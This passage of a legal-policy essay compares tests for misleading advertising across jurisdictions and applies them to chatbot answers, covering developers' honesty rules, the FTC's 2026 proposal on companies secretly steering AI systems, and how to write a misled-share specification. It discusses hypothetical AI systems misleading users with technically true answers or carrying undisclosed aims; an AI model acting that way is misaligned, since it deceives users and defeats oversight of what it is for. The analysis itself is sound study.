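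*Who is the average consumer? (2024)*, a commentary on the ruling, argues that more data would not settle the matter, because judges who describe the average consumer are deciding how much protection consumers should have, and neither behavioral science nor AI can answer that question of values. This fairly describes what the judges do, but a standard set this way gives sellers little help in checking a label before printing it. They could at least test a label against a percentage.

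### Two settings on an Android phone

Under Australian law, one imaginary reader cannot stand for everyone. The leading recent example is Justice Thomas Thawley's 2021 decision in the Federal Court of Australia, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google LLC (No 2)*. The Commission (ACCC), the country's consumer regulator, sued Google over two settings that Android phones had in 2017 and 2018.

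One setting, "Location History", was off by default. The other, "Web & App Activity", was on by default, and its name did not suggest any connection to location. While it was on, Google could collect, store and use a person's location data even if "Location History" was off. Google's screens led some people to believe that "Location History" alone controlled whether Google could do this.

Thawley examined three situations in which people might have dealt with these settings, including setting up a new account. The court accepted expert evidence from behavioral economics about how people respond to information on screens, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Key learnings from ACCC v Google (No 2) for disclosing data practices*. Thawley found that Google had misled some reasonable users but not all of them, and the regulator won only part of its case. The court later ordered Google to pay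 A$60 million, according to the ACCC's *Google LLC to pay $60 million for misleading representations*.

The law firm Allens' *Federal Court makes landmark decision on data transparency* explains why a single hypothetical user was not enough. One hypothetical person may suit defamation cases, where courts have traditionally looked for one meaning in the disputed words, but consumer law protects ordinary consumers, who differ from one another. Conduct can therefore be misleading even if 51 percent or more of consumers are not misled.

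Australian judges have often asked whether a "not insignificant number" of reasonable people in the audience would be misled, and Allens summarizes the Google ruling in those terms. But Startup Daily quotes Thawley as saying that the number or proportion of reasonable users misled "does not matter for the purposes of establishing contraventions". If so, asking whether the number is "not insignificant" adds nothing to asking whether the people were reasonable.

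Thawley's approach goes further than the FTC's rule, because a rare misunderstanding can count as long as it is reasonable. In the American swimming aid case of 1963, Elman excused misunderstandings that were both unreasonable and rare. Under Thawley's approach, the result depends almost entirely on whether the misunderstanding is reasonable, so a court that doesn't count readers needs some other way to tell a sensible minority from an eccentric one. This was not hard in the Google case, since the names and default positions of the settings made the mistake easy to understand.

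### Private suits in the United States

American consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they rely mainly on state laws. In California the usual test comes from *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003). Lavie suffered stomach bleeding after taking the painkiller Aleve, whose advertisements said it was gentler on the stomach lining than aspirin. The state's attorney general urged the court to protect the least sophisticated consumer. The court refused and ruled against Lavie. It asked whether the advertising would probably mislead "a significant portion of the general consuming public or of targeted consumers", acting reasonably in the circumstances.

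The wording resembles the FTC's, and the court gave no percentage either, but judges use it differently. Most disputes about labels first reach a judge on the seller's motion to dismiss, before anyone has presented evidence. The judge asks whether enough reasonable shoppers would plausibly be misled, and can dismiss the case if she thinks they would not.

The results are hard to predict. Koester's *Let's Be Reasonable* compares two suits by parents. One was over Gerber fruit juice snacks that contained almost no fruit juice. A trial judge dismissed it, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2008 and said that shoppers need not check the fine print to avoid being misled. The other was over an Orgain protein shake labeled "vanilla bean flavor" that contained only traces of vanilla. A federal judge in Illinois dismissed it in 2021, on the view that the ingredient list would have cleared up any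 doubt. Koester wants the Supreme Court to define the reasonable consumer for all courts.

Appellate judges have since argued about when shoppers must read the back of a package. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit considered products labeled "100% Grated Parmesan Cheese" that also contained cellulose. In the plaintiffs' surveys, 85 to 95 percent of people took the label to mean that the product was all cheese. The sellers argued that "100%" might refer only to the grating or to the Parmesan, and that the ingredient list resolved the ambiguity. The court let the case continue because many reasonable shoppers do not study the back of a package in the supermarket.

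In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that the name of Pantene "Nature Fusion" shampoo was ambiguous, so a reasonable shopper could be expected to check the ingredients on the back. It discounted the plaintiff's survey because the participants had not seen the back label. The court narrowed this rule in 2024, in a case about Huggies "plant-based" wipes. It held that a front label is ambiguous only if reasonable shoppers would necessarily need more information before concluding that it makes a particular claim, not merely because it can have two meanings. The suit went ahead for packages with no qualification on the front, but not for those with an asterisk leading to "70%+ by weight".

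Under the FTC's rule, a second reasonable reading exposes the seller to liability if that reading is false. In the shampoo case, a second reading helped the seller because it gave shoppers a reason to look further. The 2024 ruling brings the Ninth Circuit closer to the FTC's rule, but a judge who thinks shoppers would need more information can still dismiss a suit without learning how many would look for it.

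### Suits between competitors

American courts count misled readers most consistently when one company sues another. The Trademark Act of 1946, or Lanham Act, lets a business sue a rival over false or misleading advertising. If the rival's claim is literally false, the court can assume that it deceives people. If the claim is literally true but misleading, the plaintiff generally has to prove what the audience understood, usually with a survey. Judges have explained that their own reaction to an advertisement is a poor guide to how its intended audience will understand it.

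A mouthwash case shows how the calculation works. In 2004 Pfizer advertised that clinical studies had proved Listerine "as effective as floss" against plaque and gingivitis. McNeil, whose parent group Johnson & Johnson sells dental floss, sued in New York. Its surveyor found that 50 percent of people who saw a commercial took it to mean that Listerine could replace floss. In a control group that had not seen the commercial, 19 percent believed this, so the net misled share was 31 percent. Judge Denny Chin granted an injunction in 2005. The case did not depend on the survey, because he also found the advertised claim literally false, since many people in the studies had probably not flossed properly.

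Lower shares have been enough. In 2002 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted 15 percent in a case about the antacid Mylanta Night Time Strength, though in 1994 it had considered 7.5 percent too few. Courts and lawyers often treat a net share of about 15 percent as a rough minimum, although no statute sets one. The company that sues has a business interest in the outcome and can usually afford a survey, unlike a shopper misled by a $4 box of fruit snacks.

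### Whether to count

The best argument for counting readers is that judges don't read like most shoppers. They are more educated, they read the disputed words slowly, and they already know what the dispute is about. Like the FTC's commissioners, they may mistake their own reading for the typical one.

On the other hand, surveys are expensive, and small changes in the questions change the result. Relying on them could also lead courts to allow a label in one EU member state and ban it in another. Courts have also worried about the readers who understand the text. In a 1996 case about a bar chart comparing the energy costs of heating systems, the German Federal Court of Justice wrote that interested readers should not lose useful information because careless ones might misunderstand it. That concern supports a higher threshold, or Craswell's comparison with a better wording, but not a refusal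 to count misled readers.

A court that uses a percentage still makes a value judgment when it decides that 15 percent is enough and 7.5 percent is not, and none of these courts has given much of a reason for its figure. But others can criticize a stated figure more easily than a choice the court may have hidden in a description of the average consumer.

Suppose a sound survey with a control group finds that 12 percent of a general audience takes a false meaning from a literally true advertisement. That meaning is reasonable and affects what people buy. The FTC has accepted shares in this range. The other tests would treat the claim as follows.

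| Test | Whose reading decides | Is a share necessary? | Size of the share | A claim misread by 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, average consumer | A notional person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect | No, though a court may use a survey for guidance | None set by EU law | Probably lawful, unless the judge thinks the average consumer would share the mistake |
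| Germany before the change of 1999 | A hasty, uncritical consumer | Yes, though judges often estimated it | Often 10% to 15% | Probably banned |
| Austria | The average consumer, with survey evidence | Not always, but a large enough share justifies a ban | More than 25% is enough | Well below the level that justifies a ban |
| Australia | Reasonable members of the audience, who may differ | Disputed | A "not insignificant number", or no minimum on Thawley's approach | Probably misleading |
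| California and similar private suits | Reasonable members of the public or of the target group | Yes, but a judge may estimate it before any evidence | A "significant portion", with no figure | Uncertain, and a judge might dismiss the suit early |
| Lanham Act, literally true claims | The audience as a survey measures it | Yes, in practice | Often about 15% net, with 7.5% too low | Borderline, and more likely to fail than succeed |

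## Since 2021: rules on misleading answers from AI systems

All these tests assume that many people see the same words. Courts disagree about whose reading counts, but everyone in the six-grain case could look at the same egg carton. When someone asks a chatbot whether a plastic bag is biodegradable, it writes an answer for that person and may word it differently for the next. A survey firm can't test the answer on its audience, because only one person saw it.

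### An audience of one

Advertisers began to make the "reasonable consumer" harder to define before chatbots did. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), Lauren Willis, a professor at Loyola Law School, said that sellers can now divide consumers so finely that they deceive "all these little groups in slightly different ways". Ceren Canal Aruoba, a consultant, contrasted this with radio and television, whose audiences received similar messages. People now get different information through their own feeds, so a court has to decide whom to compare them with before it can judge whether they are reasonable.

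The 1983 policy deals with part of the problem, because when a seller targets a group, the FTC measures the misled share within that group. Suppose a seller sorts 100,000 shoppers into 50 groups of 2,000 and writes a different advertisement for each. Each advertisement gives 15 percent of its group a false belief, and the belief is different in every group. The seller has misled 15,000 people, but only 300 hold any one of the false beliefs. Those 300 are 0.3 percent of all shoppers, which is too small to be significant, but they are 15 percent of their group, which is in the range the FTC has accepted. However, the agency might need 50 surveys to prove it, which would cost almost $1.9 million at the $37,500 price of Stewart's survey in the ECM case.

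A chatbot's answer divides the audience down to a single reader. The misled share is then either zero or 100 percent, so there is no minority to count. A court could still ask whether that reader's mistake was reasonable, much as Thawley did in the Google case. But applying the FTC's rule requires choosing a larger audience, such as everyone who might have asked the same question or everyone who received a particular wording.

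The share of people misled depends on whether it is measured among those who read a particular answer or among everyone who asked. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a bag. It tells 20 of them only that the bag is biodegradable, and 8 of those expect it to disappear from a landfill within five years. It tells the other 80 that the bag breaks down only under certain conditions, and 4 of those still expect it to disappear. The short answer has misled 40 percent of the people who read it, while all the answers together have misled 12 percent of the people who asked.

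Unlike a label, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions and ask what the reader wants to know. But people rarely ask about a belief they don't doubt. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, told Bloomberg Law that consumers may trust AI shopping agents more because they see them as helpers. If he is right, the same words could mislead more people when they come from an agent than when they appear on a label.

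### The 2021 proposal

Owain Evans and colleagues proposed a standard for AI answers in *Truthful AI* (2021), about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They noted that norms and laws already govern human falsehoods, including laws against fraud, perjury and defamation. Many of these depend on what the speaker knew or intended, which is hard to establish for a machine. The researchers therefore suggested that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would rise as the technology improved, and institutions would evaluate systems before and after release.

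This standard mostly left out misleading true statements. Evans and colleagues recognized that a system could mislead people by choosing which truths to state, but they treated avoiding this as a more demanding goal. It is practical to begin with falsehoods because an evaluator who knows the facts can judge whether a statement is false. To judge whether it misleads, the evaluator also has to know what people will believe after reading it, which was the main dispute in the FTC's case against ECM.

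"Truthful AI" (2021) suggests that users could protect themselves by asking a system whether its last answer was misleading. A system that reliably avoids falsehoods would have to reply truthfully. This would help a careful reader who wonders what "biodegradable" means on a bag's label, but not a shopper who already feels sure that the bag will be gone in five years and so wouldn't ask.

Evans and colleagues also worried that political interests could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship and propaganda. Critics raised a similar objection when the FTC proposed a policy on AI accuracy in 2026.

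### What developers tell their models

AI companies have since written their own rules on honesty. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions told models not to mislead users, either by intentionally saying something untrue or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A true answer could therefore break the rule if the model left out something important on purpose. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

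Anthropic set similar expectations for its model, Claude, in the January 2026 version of a document it calls a constitution. It told Claude to almost never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by intentionally creating false impressions with technically true statements or selective framing. It also asked Claude to volunteer relevant information by default.

Both companies' honesty rules depend on intention, but the FTC's rule does not. If a model answered "Yes, that bag is biodegradable" without intending to mislead, it would break neither company's rule against deception, even if a fifth of readers then expected the bag to decay completely within five years. The label on plastic bags had about that effect in Frederick's survey. Anthropic's request to volunteer relevant information comes closer to covering this case, because a sentence about landfills would correct many of those readers.

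Anthropic does tell Claude to think about a range of people, though for another purpose. Claude usually can't check who is writing to it, so the constitution recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and asking which response would be best overall. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. It can help with other requests even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage. This resembles the position of Bailey and Pertschuk, the FTC commissioners who required a smaller share of buyers to be misled when the harm was greater.

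The exercise is about what senders might do with an answer, not how they might misunderstand it. But in a chat the sender is also the reader, so Claude could use the same imagined group to consider how many people would form a false belief. Anthropic did not say what share of misled readers would be too high.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec instead told its models, when a request is unclear, to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking the user a question. This advice concerns one user at a time, but it could still prevent a misunderstanding about the bag, since a model can ask whether the user plans to compost it or put it in the trash.

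### The FTC's proposal

The FTC's 2026 proposal covers what companies promise, not how a model should word an answer. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to explain when Section 5 overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order set a 90-day deadline, which fell in March 2026, and some web pages wrongly date the statement to that month. According to Moriarty's *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), the agency missed the deadline. The commissioners released a proposal on July 1, and the FTC accepted comments until July 31. At the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal.

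The FTC reasons that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. According to passages in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, consumers therefore reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. They have "no basis to believe" that a company has given its system an undisclosed ideological aim. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, quotes a related passage in which the FTC calls truth and accuracy "implicit objectives" in many user requests.

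On this theory, a company would probably deceive users if it steered its system toward some other objective without telling them. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what its developers consider "historical injustices". The FTC also worries that companies will alter answers to avoid liability under Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems.

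The expectation concerns the system's aim, not the accuracy of every answer. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC would not treat hallucinations, meaning false answers that result from the technology's limits, as deception by themselves. A company could still break the law by misstating how often they occur.

Moriarty, a former adviser to an FTC chair, points out that the FTC would apply its ban on deception to statements about AI models, not to statements by them. The agency's earlier AI cases concerned companies' claims about their products. It acted against DoNotPay for claiming that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and against Workado over its claims about the accuracy of a tool that detects AI-written text. A chatbot's answers could help prove that a company had described its product falsely, but the company's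 description would be the deceptive claim.

So the proposal would not cover the shopper with the plastic bag. If a general-purpose chatbot with no hidden aim says truthfully that the bag is biodegradable, the FTC's theory does not apply, no matter how many people misunderstand the answer. If the bag's seller runs the chatbot, the ordinary advertising rules would presumably apply, because the seller would be making the claim.

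Moriarty thinks the theory's reasoning could cover any reasonable expectation about an AI product. For example, users may expect a chatbot to recommend products that serve their interests rather than an advertiser's. A company whose chatbot did otherwise would have to say so clearly.

### The evidence on what consumers expect

The FTC gives no figure for how many consumers expect AI systems to aim only at accuracy. Its main evidence is marketing, such as xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the FTC also cites a Forbes column reporting, based on Anthropic's research, that over 90 percent of users do not fact-check what AI systems tell them.

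Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, replies that the 90 percent figure may show that people rely on AI systems, but not what people think companies train those systems to do. People who never check an answer might still expect the system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that AI systems often pursue several objectives at once and that this often matches what consumers expect.

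Sayyed concludes that the FTC needs copy tests, surveys or consumer testimony for each company and each claim. This is right for vague slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which the proposal also quotes, but less clear for "truth-seeking", which Sayyed would also classify as puffery. As in *Kraft*, the commissioners could rely on their own reading of the advertisement and plausibly find that "truth-seeking" implies at least an effort to find the truth.

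The significant minority rule makes deception easier for the FTC to prove than its critics suggest. The agency would not have to show that most users expect an AI system to put accuracy first, since 15 percent might be enough if the expectation is reasonable.

A copy test of this claim would be fairly simple. Researchers could show one group a chatbot's home page and a control group the same page without the words about truth or accuracy, then ask both what the system tries to do. Suppose 60 percent of the first group and 55 percent of the control group say that it tries only to give accurate answers. If the company had secretly given the system another aim, the net misled share would be only 5 percentage points, because most of the people who were wrong about the system would have been wrong without the slogan.

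The FTC could then argue that the company took advantage of a belief people already held. The proposal supports this argument by attributing consumers' expectations partly to the "inherent value proposition" of AI systems as tools for solving human problems. Moriarty thinks this conflicts with the 1984 International Harvester decision. In that case, the FTC's lawyers argued that merely offering a product for sale implied that it was reasonably safe. The Commission refused to call such silence deceptive, because the concept would then have almost no limits. But it has sometimes presumed what buyers believe, as it did for the nearly new used car in 1975, and sometimes demanded evidence, as in the case about Alaskan craft goods. The craft goods case seems the better model for AI systems, because they are new and people's ideas about them vary.

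Sayyed also cites the 1983 letter's point about repeat customers, who keep sellers of cheap products honest if they can easily judge what they buy. Many people use AI services every day and can compare them side by side. But the 90 percent figure weakens this argument, because people who don't check a system's answers can't easily tell when those answers are slanted. Sayyed accepts that some answers are harder to evaluate than others.

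### What a company would have to disclose

A company could avoid liability by making clear that it is prioritizing objectives different from those consumers requested or would otherwise expect, according to the FTC explanation reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and a single notice that later marketing obscured probably would not be either. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be.

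The FTC does not provide disclosure wording that would satisfy it. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could simply state that it designs its system's answers to comply with the law, including the law against discrimination. The FTC's test is whether a disclosure is adequate to change consumers' expectations, which a survey can measure. Earlier results suggest that changing them could be difficult. In the window advertisement study, 37 percent of people still answered "47 percent" when a prominent footnote gave the average saving.

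Sayyed objects that the FTC would not require disclosure evenly. The proposal exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content the First Amendment does not protect, although a user whose request is refused also does not get what she asked for. He would require disclosure of any objective, whatever its politics, if evidence shows that consumers expect otherwise and that the difference matters to them. This fits the 1983 policy better than the FTC's list of exceptions does, because the agency has not shown that the exceptions match what consumers expect, though they may well do so.

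### Three replies about expectations

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group that applies economics to law, responds to the FTC by quoting six AI providers' warnings to users that answers may be inaccurate. The six include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". No provider promises perfect accuracy or complete neutrality in its policies, so ICLE sees little basis for concluding that a reasonable consumer would expect either.

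These warnings are mostly about mistakes, and someone can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still assume that its developer has not slanted it on purpose. Most of the warnings ICLE quotes are also in terms of service, which the FTC considers a poor place to correct a false impression. ICLE accepts that terms of service can't always correct one, but it thinks the specific warnings outweigh the broad marketing claims. ICLE's point about neutrality is stronger, because the FTC has to infer a promise of neutrality from words such as "truth-seeking" and "accurate".

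In their joint comment *In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) note that the FTC cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. They also argue that the marketing the FTC quotes disproves the agency's premise. Grok's maker offers "unfiltered answers", while Anthropic advertises safety as well as accuracy, so, they say, consumers can see that these systems have different aims and choose among them.

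The lack of a survey is a weakness. The argument about marketing is less convincing because the FTC has to consider consumers who never compare the slogans. Even if most people notice that Anthropic advertises safety, a significant minority may not, or may think "safe" means only that the product protects their data.

The three groups add that nobody can say what a system's answers would be without its developer's influence. Developers make choices throughout training, both when a model learns from a large body of text and when they train it further to answer questions usefully. This makes it hard to tell which answers a company has distorted. The difficulty matters less if the company has an internal document instructing staff to change factual answers, which is the kind of case the FTC describes.

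An alternative proposal is for the government to require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model. The proposal cites a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some transparency of this kind. Journalists and researchers could check the published prompts, but few ordinary users would read them, so the requirement might do little to change what most people expect.

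In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy organization EPIC argues instead that consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state law, and expect AI systems not to discriminate against them when they apply for a job, a loan or an apartment. It cites polling in which 75 percent of people supported requiring companies to prove that AI systems used for such decisions do not discriminate, and 66 percent supported testing systems for racial and gender bias. The polling shows what rules people want, not what they believe companies already do. People may support such rules because they suspect that the systems discriminate.

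EFF, its partners and ICLE also argue that the First Amendment protects developers' choices about what their systems write. These groups and EPIC all dispute the FTC's suggestion that Section 5 could override state AI laws.

If EPIC and the FTC are both partly right, a company could mislead people whichever way it designs its system. Suppose 30 percent of the employers and applicants who use a hiring tool expect its scores to be free of any adjustment for fairness, and another 25 percent expect the developer to have adjusted them to prevent discrimination. Each group is large enough to be a significant minority, so unless the developer discloses its choice, it would mislead the first group by adjusting the scores or the second by leaving them alone.

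## Writing the rule as a specification for an AI system

A developer who wants an AI system to follow the significant minority rule has to state it in a form that an auditor or a program can check, which engineers call a specification. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for writing specifications for language models. One example requires a model to respond safely at least 99 percent of the time over a stated collection of prompts meant to elicit harm. Like the significant minority rule, this requirement names a population and a share of it, although the FTC has never reduced its rule to a formula.

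### The rule as a formula

Let t be a text and D its audience. Let t₀ be the control text, which leaves out the disputed claim, and let θ (theta) be the threshold. For any reading m, write P(m | t) for the share of D that takes m from t. The text t is deceptive if there is a reading m for which all of these are true:

- m is false
- m is material
- m is reasonable
- P(m | t) − P(m | t₀) ≥ θ

The difference in the last line is the net misled share. One such reading is enough, no matter how many readers take a true meaning from the text.

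Each line of the specification leaves something to decide. The FTC also treats a claim as deceptive if the seller has no reasonable basis for it, because buyers assume that the seller has one. A chatbot's specification would therefore have to define "false" as "false or unsupported".

A specification can judge materiality for a false reading in general or separately for each reader who takes it. Suppose 20 percent of readers take a false meaning from an answer, but only a quarter of them would act differently because of it. The formula counts all 20 percent as long as the reading is material in general. If the specification included materiality in the probability, it would count only the 5 percent who would act differently.

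When t is a chatbot's answer, the specification also needs to define the control text. If the control is no answer, the net misled share measures the whole answer's effect on people's beliefs. If the control is the same answer with one sentence removed, the share measures only the effect of that sentence.

Subtracting the control group's share can undercount the people an answer misleads. If an answer gives 15 of 100 readers a false belief and corrects it in 15 others, the net misled share is zero. Researchers cannot detect this with a survey that shows each person only one version. In Frederick's survey for the ECM case, 41 percent of people expected a labeled plastic bag to decompose within five years, against 21 percent for an unlabeled one. The label therefore gave at least 20 percent of people the false belief. If it had also corrected everyone who already held that belief, it would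 have misled the full 41 percent.

### One answer under four tests

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a shopping bag is biodegradable, and it answers, "Yes, this bag is biodegradable," although the bag will last for decades in a landfill. If people react to the answer as Frederick's respondents reacted to the label, the net misled share is 20 percentage points, so the answer is deceptive under a 10 percent threshold.

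A single-meaning test could give the opposite result. The evaluator decides what the answer conveys as a whole and checks whether that is true. Since 59 of 100 readers do not expect the bag to be gone in five years, she could reasonably conclude that the answer conveys only that the plastic can decay. *ASSERT* (2026), a procedure for auditing generative AI systems, comes close to this kind of test. It defines deception without reference to intent, so it is closer to the FTC's rule than the AI developers' own honesty rules are. But it excludes incomplete answers that do not create "a materially misleading overall impression", and an evaluator who looks for one overall impression can easily miss the impression a minority of readers get.

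When scores are averaged over readers, one reader's gain can offset another's loss. Suppose the evaluator asks people whether bacteria can break down the plastic and whether the bag will be gone from a landfill within five years. The chatbot's answer raises the share who are right about bacteria from 50 to 90 percent and lowers the share who are right about the landfill from 79 to 59 percent. The average score rises from 1.29 to 1.49 out of 2, so the answer passes. Averaging the beliefs themselves would be worse. If 41 readers expect the bag to last 5 years and 59 expect 85, the average is about 52 years, which may be close to the truth even though nobody believes it.

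A test that forbids misleading anyone would reject the answer, but also nearly every other answer. A more careful answer would be "Only in an industrial composting plant. In a landfill it will last for decades." Suppose 23 percent of readers still expect the bag to be gone from a landfill in five years, so the net misled share is 2 points, and 85 percent are right about bacteria.

| Test | "Yes, this bag is biodegradable." | The more careful answer |
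|---|---|---|
| Significant minority, threshold 10% | Fails, with 20 points net | Passes, with 2 points net |
| Single meaning | Probably passes | Passes |
| Average over readers | Passes, with a score of 1.49 against 1.29 for no answer | Passes, with a score of 1.62 |
| Nobody misled | Fails | Fails |

Only the significant minority test can separate the two answers, and whether it does depends on the threshold. Both would pass at 25 percent and fail at 1 percent.

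### Reasonable readers or reasonable readings

The 1983 letter uses "reasonable" in two ways. In the main text, the FTC asks whether the consumer's interpretation is reasonable, which makes "reasonable" a condition on m. In note 20, it counts "reasonable consumers", which makes the word a condition on who belongs to D. In practice, the FTC judges whether the interpretation is reasonable.

A specification could filter readers if it defined a reasonable reader in advance, by something other than the answer in dispute. For example, it could count only people who can say afterward what the text was about. Suppose that 12 of 100 people take a false meaning from an answer and that 30 people fail this check. If only 2 of the 12 are among the 30, the misled share rises to 10 of 70, or 14 percent. If 9 of them are, it falls to 3 of 70, or 4 percent. The filter helps the developer only when people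 who fail the check are misled more often than people who pass it.

The definition of a reasonable reader must not depend on whether the reader holds the false belief. If it excludes anyone who would believe that the bag disappears in five years, the share of reasonable readers who are misled is zero, whatever the survey finds.

It is harder to decide whether a reading is reasonable simply because enough people hold it. When ECM argued that its misled customers were unscientific, Stranch quoted a 1985 decision in a tobacco case, which held that "the public's impression is the only true measure of deceptiveness". Taken literally, this makes the third line of the formula redundant, because any false reading common enough to meet the threshold is automatically reasonable. For example, if a survey found that 15 percent of Americans believed all Danish pastry came from Denmark, that belief would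 count as reasonable and bakers would have to rename the pastry.

In her dissent, Ohlhausen instead asked what "the average or typical consumer" would perceive, in the words of an FTC press release (2015). As a specification, this replaces the population D with one representative reader and so returns to a single-meaning test.

A workable specification probably has to test separately how many readers hold a reading and whether that reading is reasonable, with a less strict test of reasonableness when the share is larger. For a reading held by 10 to 30 percent of readers, an evaluator could require an independent reason to accept it, such as a dictionary sense of the word or a fact that the answer left out. Above 30 percent, she could presume that the reading is reasonable unless the developer shows otherwise. The 30 percent figure fits the Commission's practice, but no rule requires it.

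### One false reading or five

Suppose an answer produces five different false readings, each held by 4 percent of readers. The answer passes a 10 percent threshold because the formula applies to each reading separately. But the total share of readers misled could be anywhere from 4 percent, if the same people hold all five readings, to 20 percent, if no one holds more than one.

The FTC's wording supports counting misled readers either separately for each interpretation or together for the whole practice. It makes a seller liable for a false interpretation, which suggests a separate count for each one. But under note 20, a practice that misleads a significant minority is deceptive, and the single practice in the example has misled a fifth of the audience.

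The same choice arises in planning under uncertainty, where a chance constraint is a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, give the example of a factory that must meet demand in at least 90 percent of possible scenarios. If the factory makes several products, the planner can require it to meet demand for each product in at least 90 percent of scenarios (an individual constraint) or to meet demand for all of them at once in at least 90 percent of scenarios (a joint constraint). If each reader is a scenario, a threshold for each reading is an individual constraint, and a limit on the total misled share is a joint one.

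Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, applies the joint form to AI answers, counting an answer as a failure if it violates any of several requirements, such as factual consistency and correct arithmetic.

An evaluator can enforce a limit on the total share of misled readers by dividing it among the individual false readings. If she allows each of the five false readings to mislead at most 2 percent of readers, the total cannot exceed 10 percent, however much the groups overlap. But she will reject some acceptable texts. If the same 3 percent of readers hold all five false beliefs, each reading exceeds its 2 percent limit although only 3 percent of readers are misled. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the mathematics, notes that this method can be too strict even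 with the best possible division of the limit.

The total share also has a weakness, because it grows with the number of readings the evaluator asks about, just as most of Jacoby's television viewers would have made at least one mistake through random error. A specification that uses the total therefore needs a fixed list of false, material readings and must also subtract the control group's total.

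Counting one reading at a time can be abused in a different way, because the result depends on how broadly the evaluator defines a reading. In the ECM case, the misled share could only grow when the Commission widened the reading from one year to five. A developer could instead split the reading into "gone in one year", "gone in two years" and so on until each was below 10 percent. The total across readings is harder to evade this way and seems closer to the rule's purpose of limiting how many people a text deceives.

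### Who is in the audience

When only one person reads an answer, a natural choice of D is everyone who might have sent the same message. A limit on each answer and a limit on all the answers to a question can give different results, so a specification could combine the two. For example, it could require that no more than one answer in 100 have a net misled share of 10 percent or more.

The developer usually knows more than anyone else about who uses its system, but it benefits from describing an audience that is hard to mislead. Suppose an answer misleads 40 percent of beginners and 5 percent of everyone else. If the developer states that beginners are 10 percent of its users, the answer misleads 8.5 percent of users overall, which stays under a 10 percent threshold. If beginners are really 30 percent of users, it misleads 15.5 percent and exceeds the threshold.

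deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, studies this problem for AI regulation in general. He proves that the error cannot be larger than the difference between the stated and actual audiences multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the example, 20 percent of the audience is in the wrong category and the failure rates differ by 35 points, so the error is at most 7 points, which is exactly what it is.

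deVadoss's remedy is to compare the stated audience with the traffic the service actually receives and penalize the developer for any difference. No finite penalty makes perfect honesty the developer's best choice, but larger penalties reduce the error that the developer has a reason to hide. deVadoss tested the idea only on simulated data. It would be harder to apply to misled readers, because a log records what people typed, which seldom shows whether they were beginners.

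Even an honest description of the audience can hide a small group. Suppose an American airline's chatbot tells customers that a voucher expires on "04/05/2027". Most of them correctly read this as April 5. But 2 percent of the airline's users come from countries that write the day first, and all of them think the voucher is good until May 4. Their reading is false, material and reasonable, but the answer still passes the rule because only 2 percent of all users are misled.

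The FTC's rule would probably not help these customers, because the airline was writing for everyone, not for their group in particular. But a chatbot that knows the customer's country is arguably addressing that customer, and a developer can write a stricter specification than the law. If the specification applies the same 10 percent threshold within each group, the date fails, and the chatbot can fix it by writing out the month.

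By deVadoss's formula, if an answer misleads everyone in one group and 5 percent of everyone else, that group can make up as much as 5.3 percent of the audience before the overall share of people misled reaches 10 percent.

This also happens with real data. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that decides which intensive care alarms to silence, with a statistical guarantee on the overall risk of silencing one wrongly. Recordings without a usable pulse signal made up 6 percent of the evaluations. With the limit set at 5 percent, the system made unsafe decisions in 16 of 213 cases in this group (7.5 percent), compared with 180 of 6,133 (2.9 percent) in recordings with complete signals. Some events were counted more than once, so the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. The higher rate in this group did not violate the guarantee, which covered only the overall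 rate.

### How many readers a test needs

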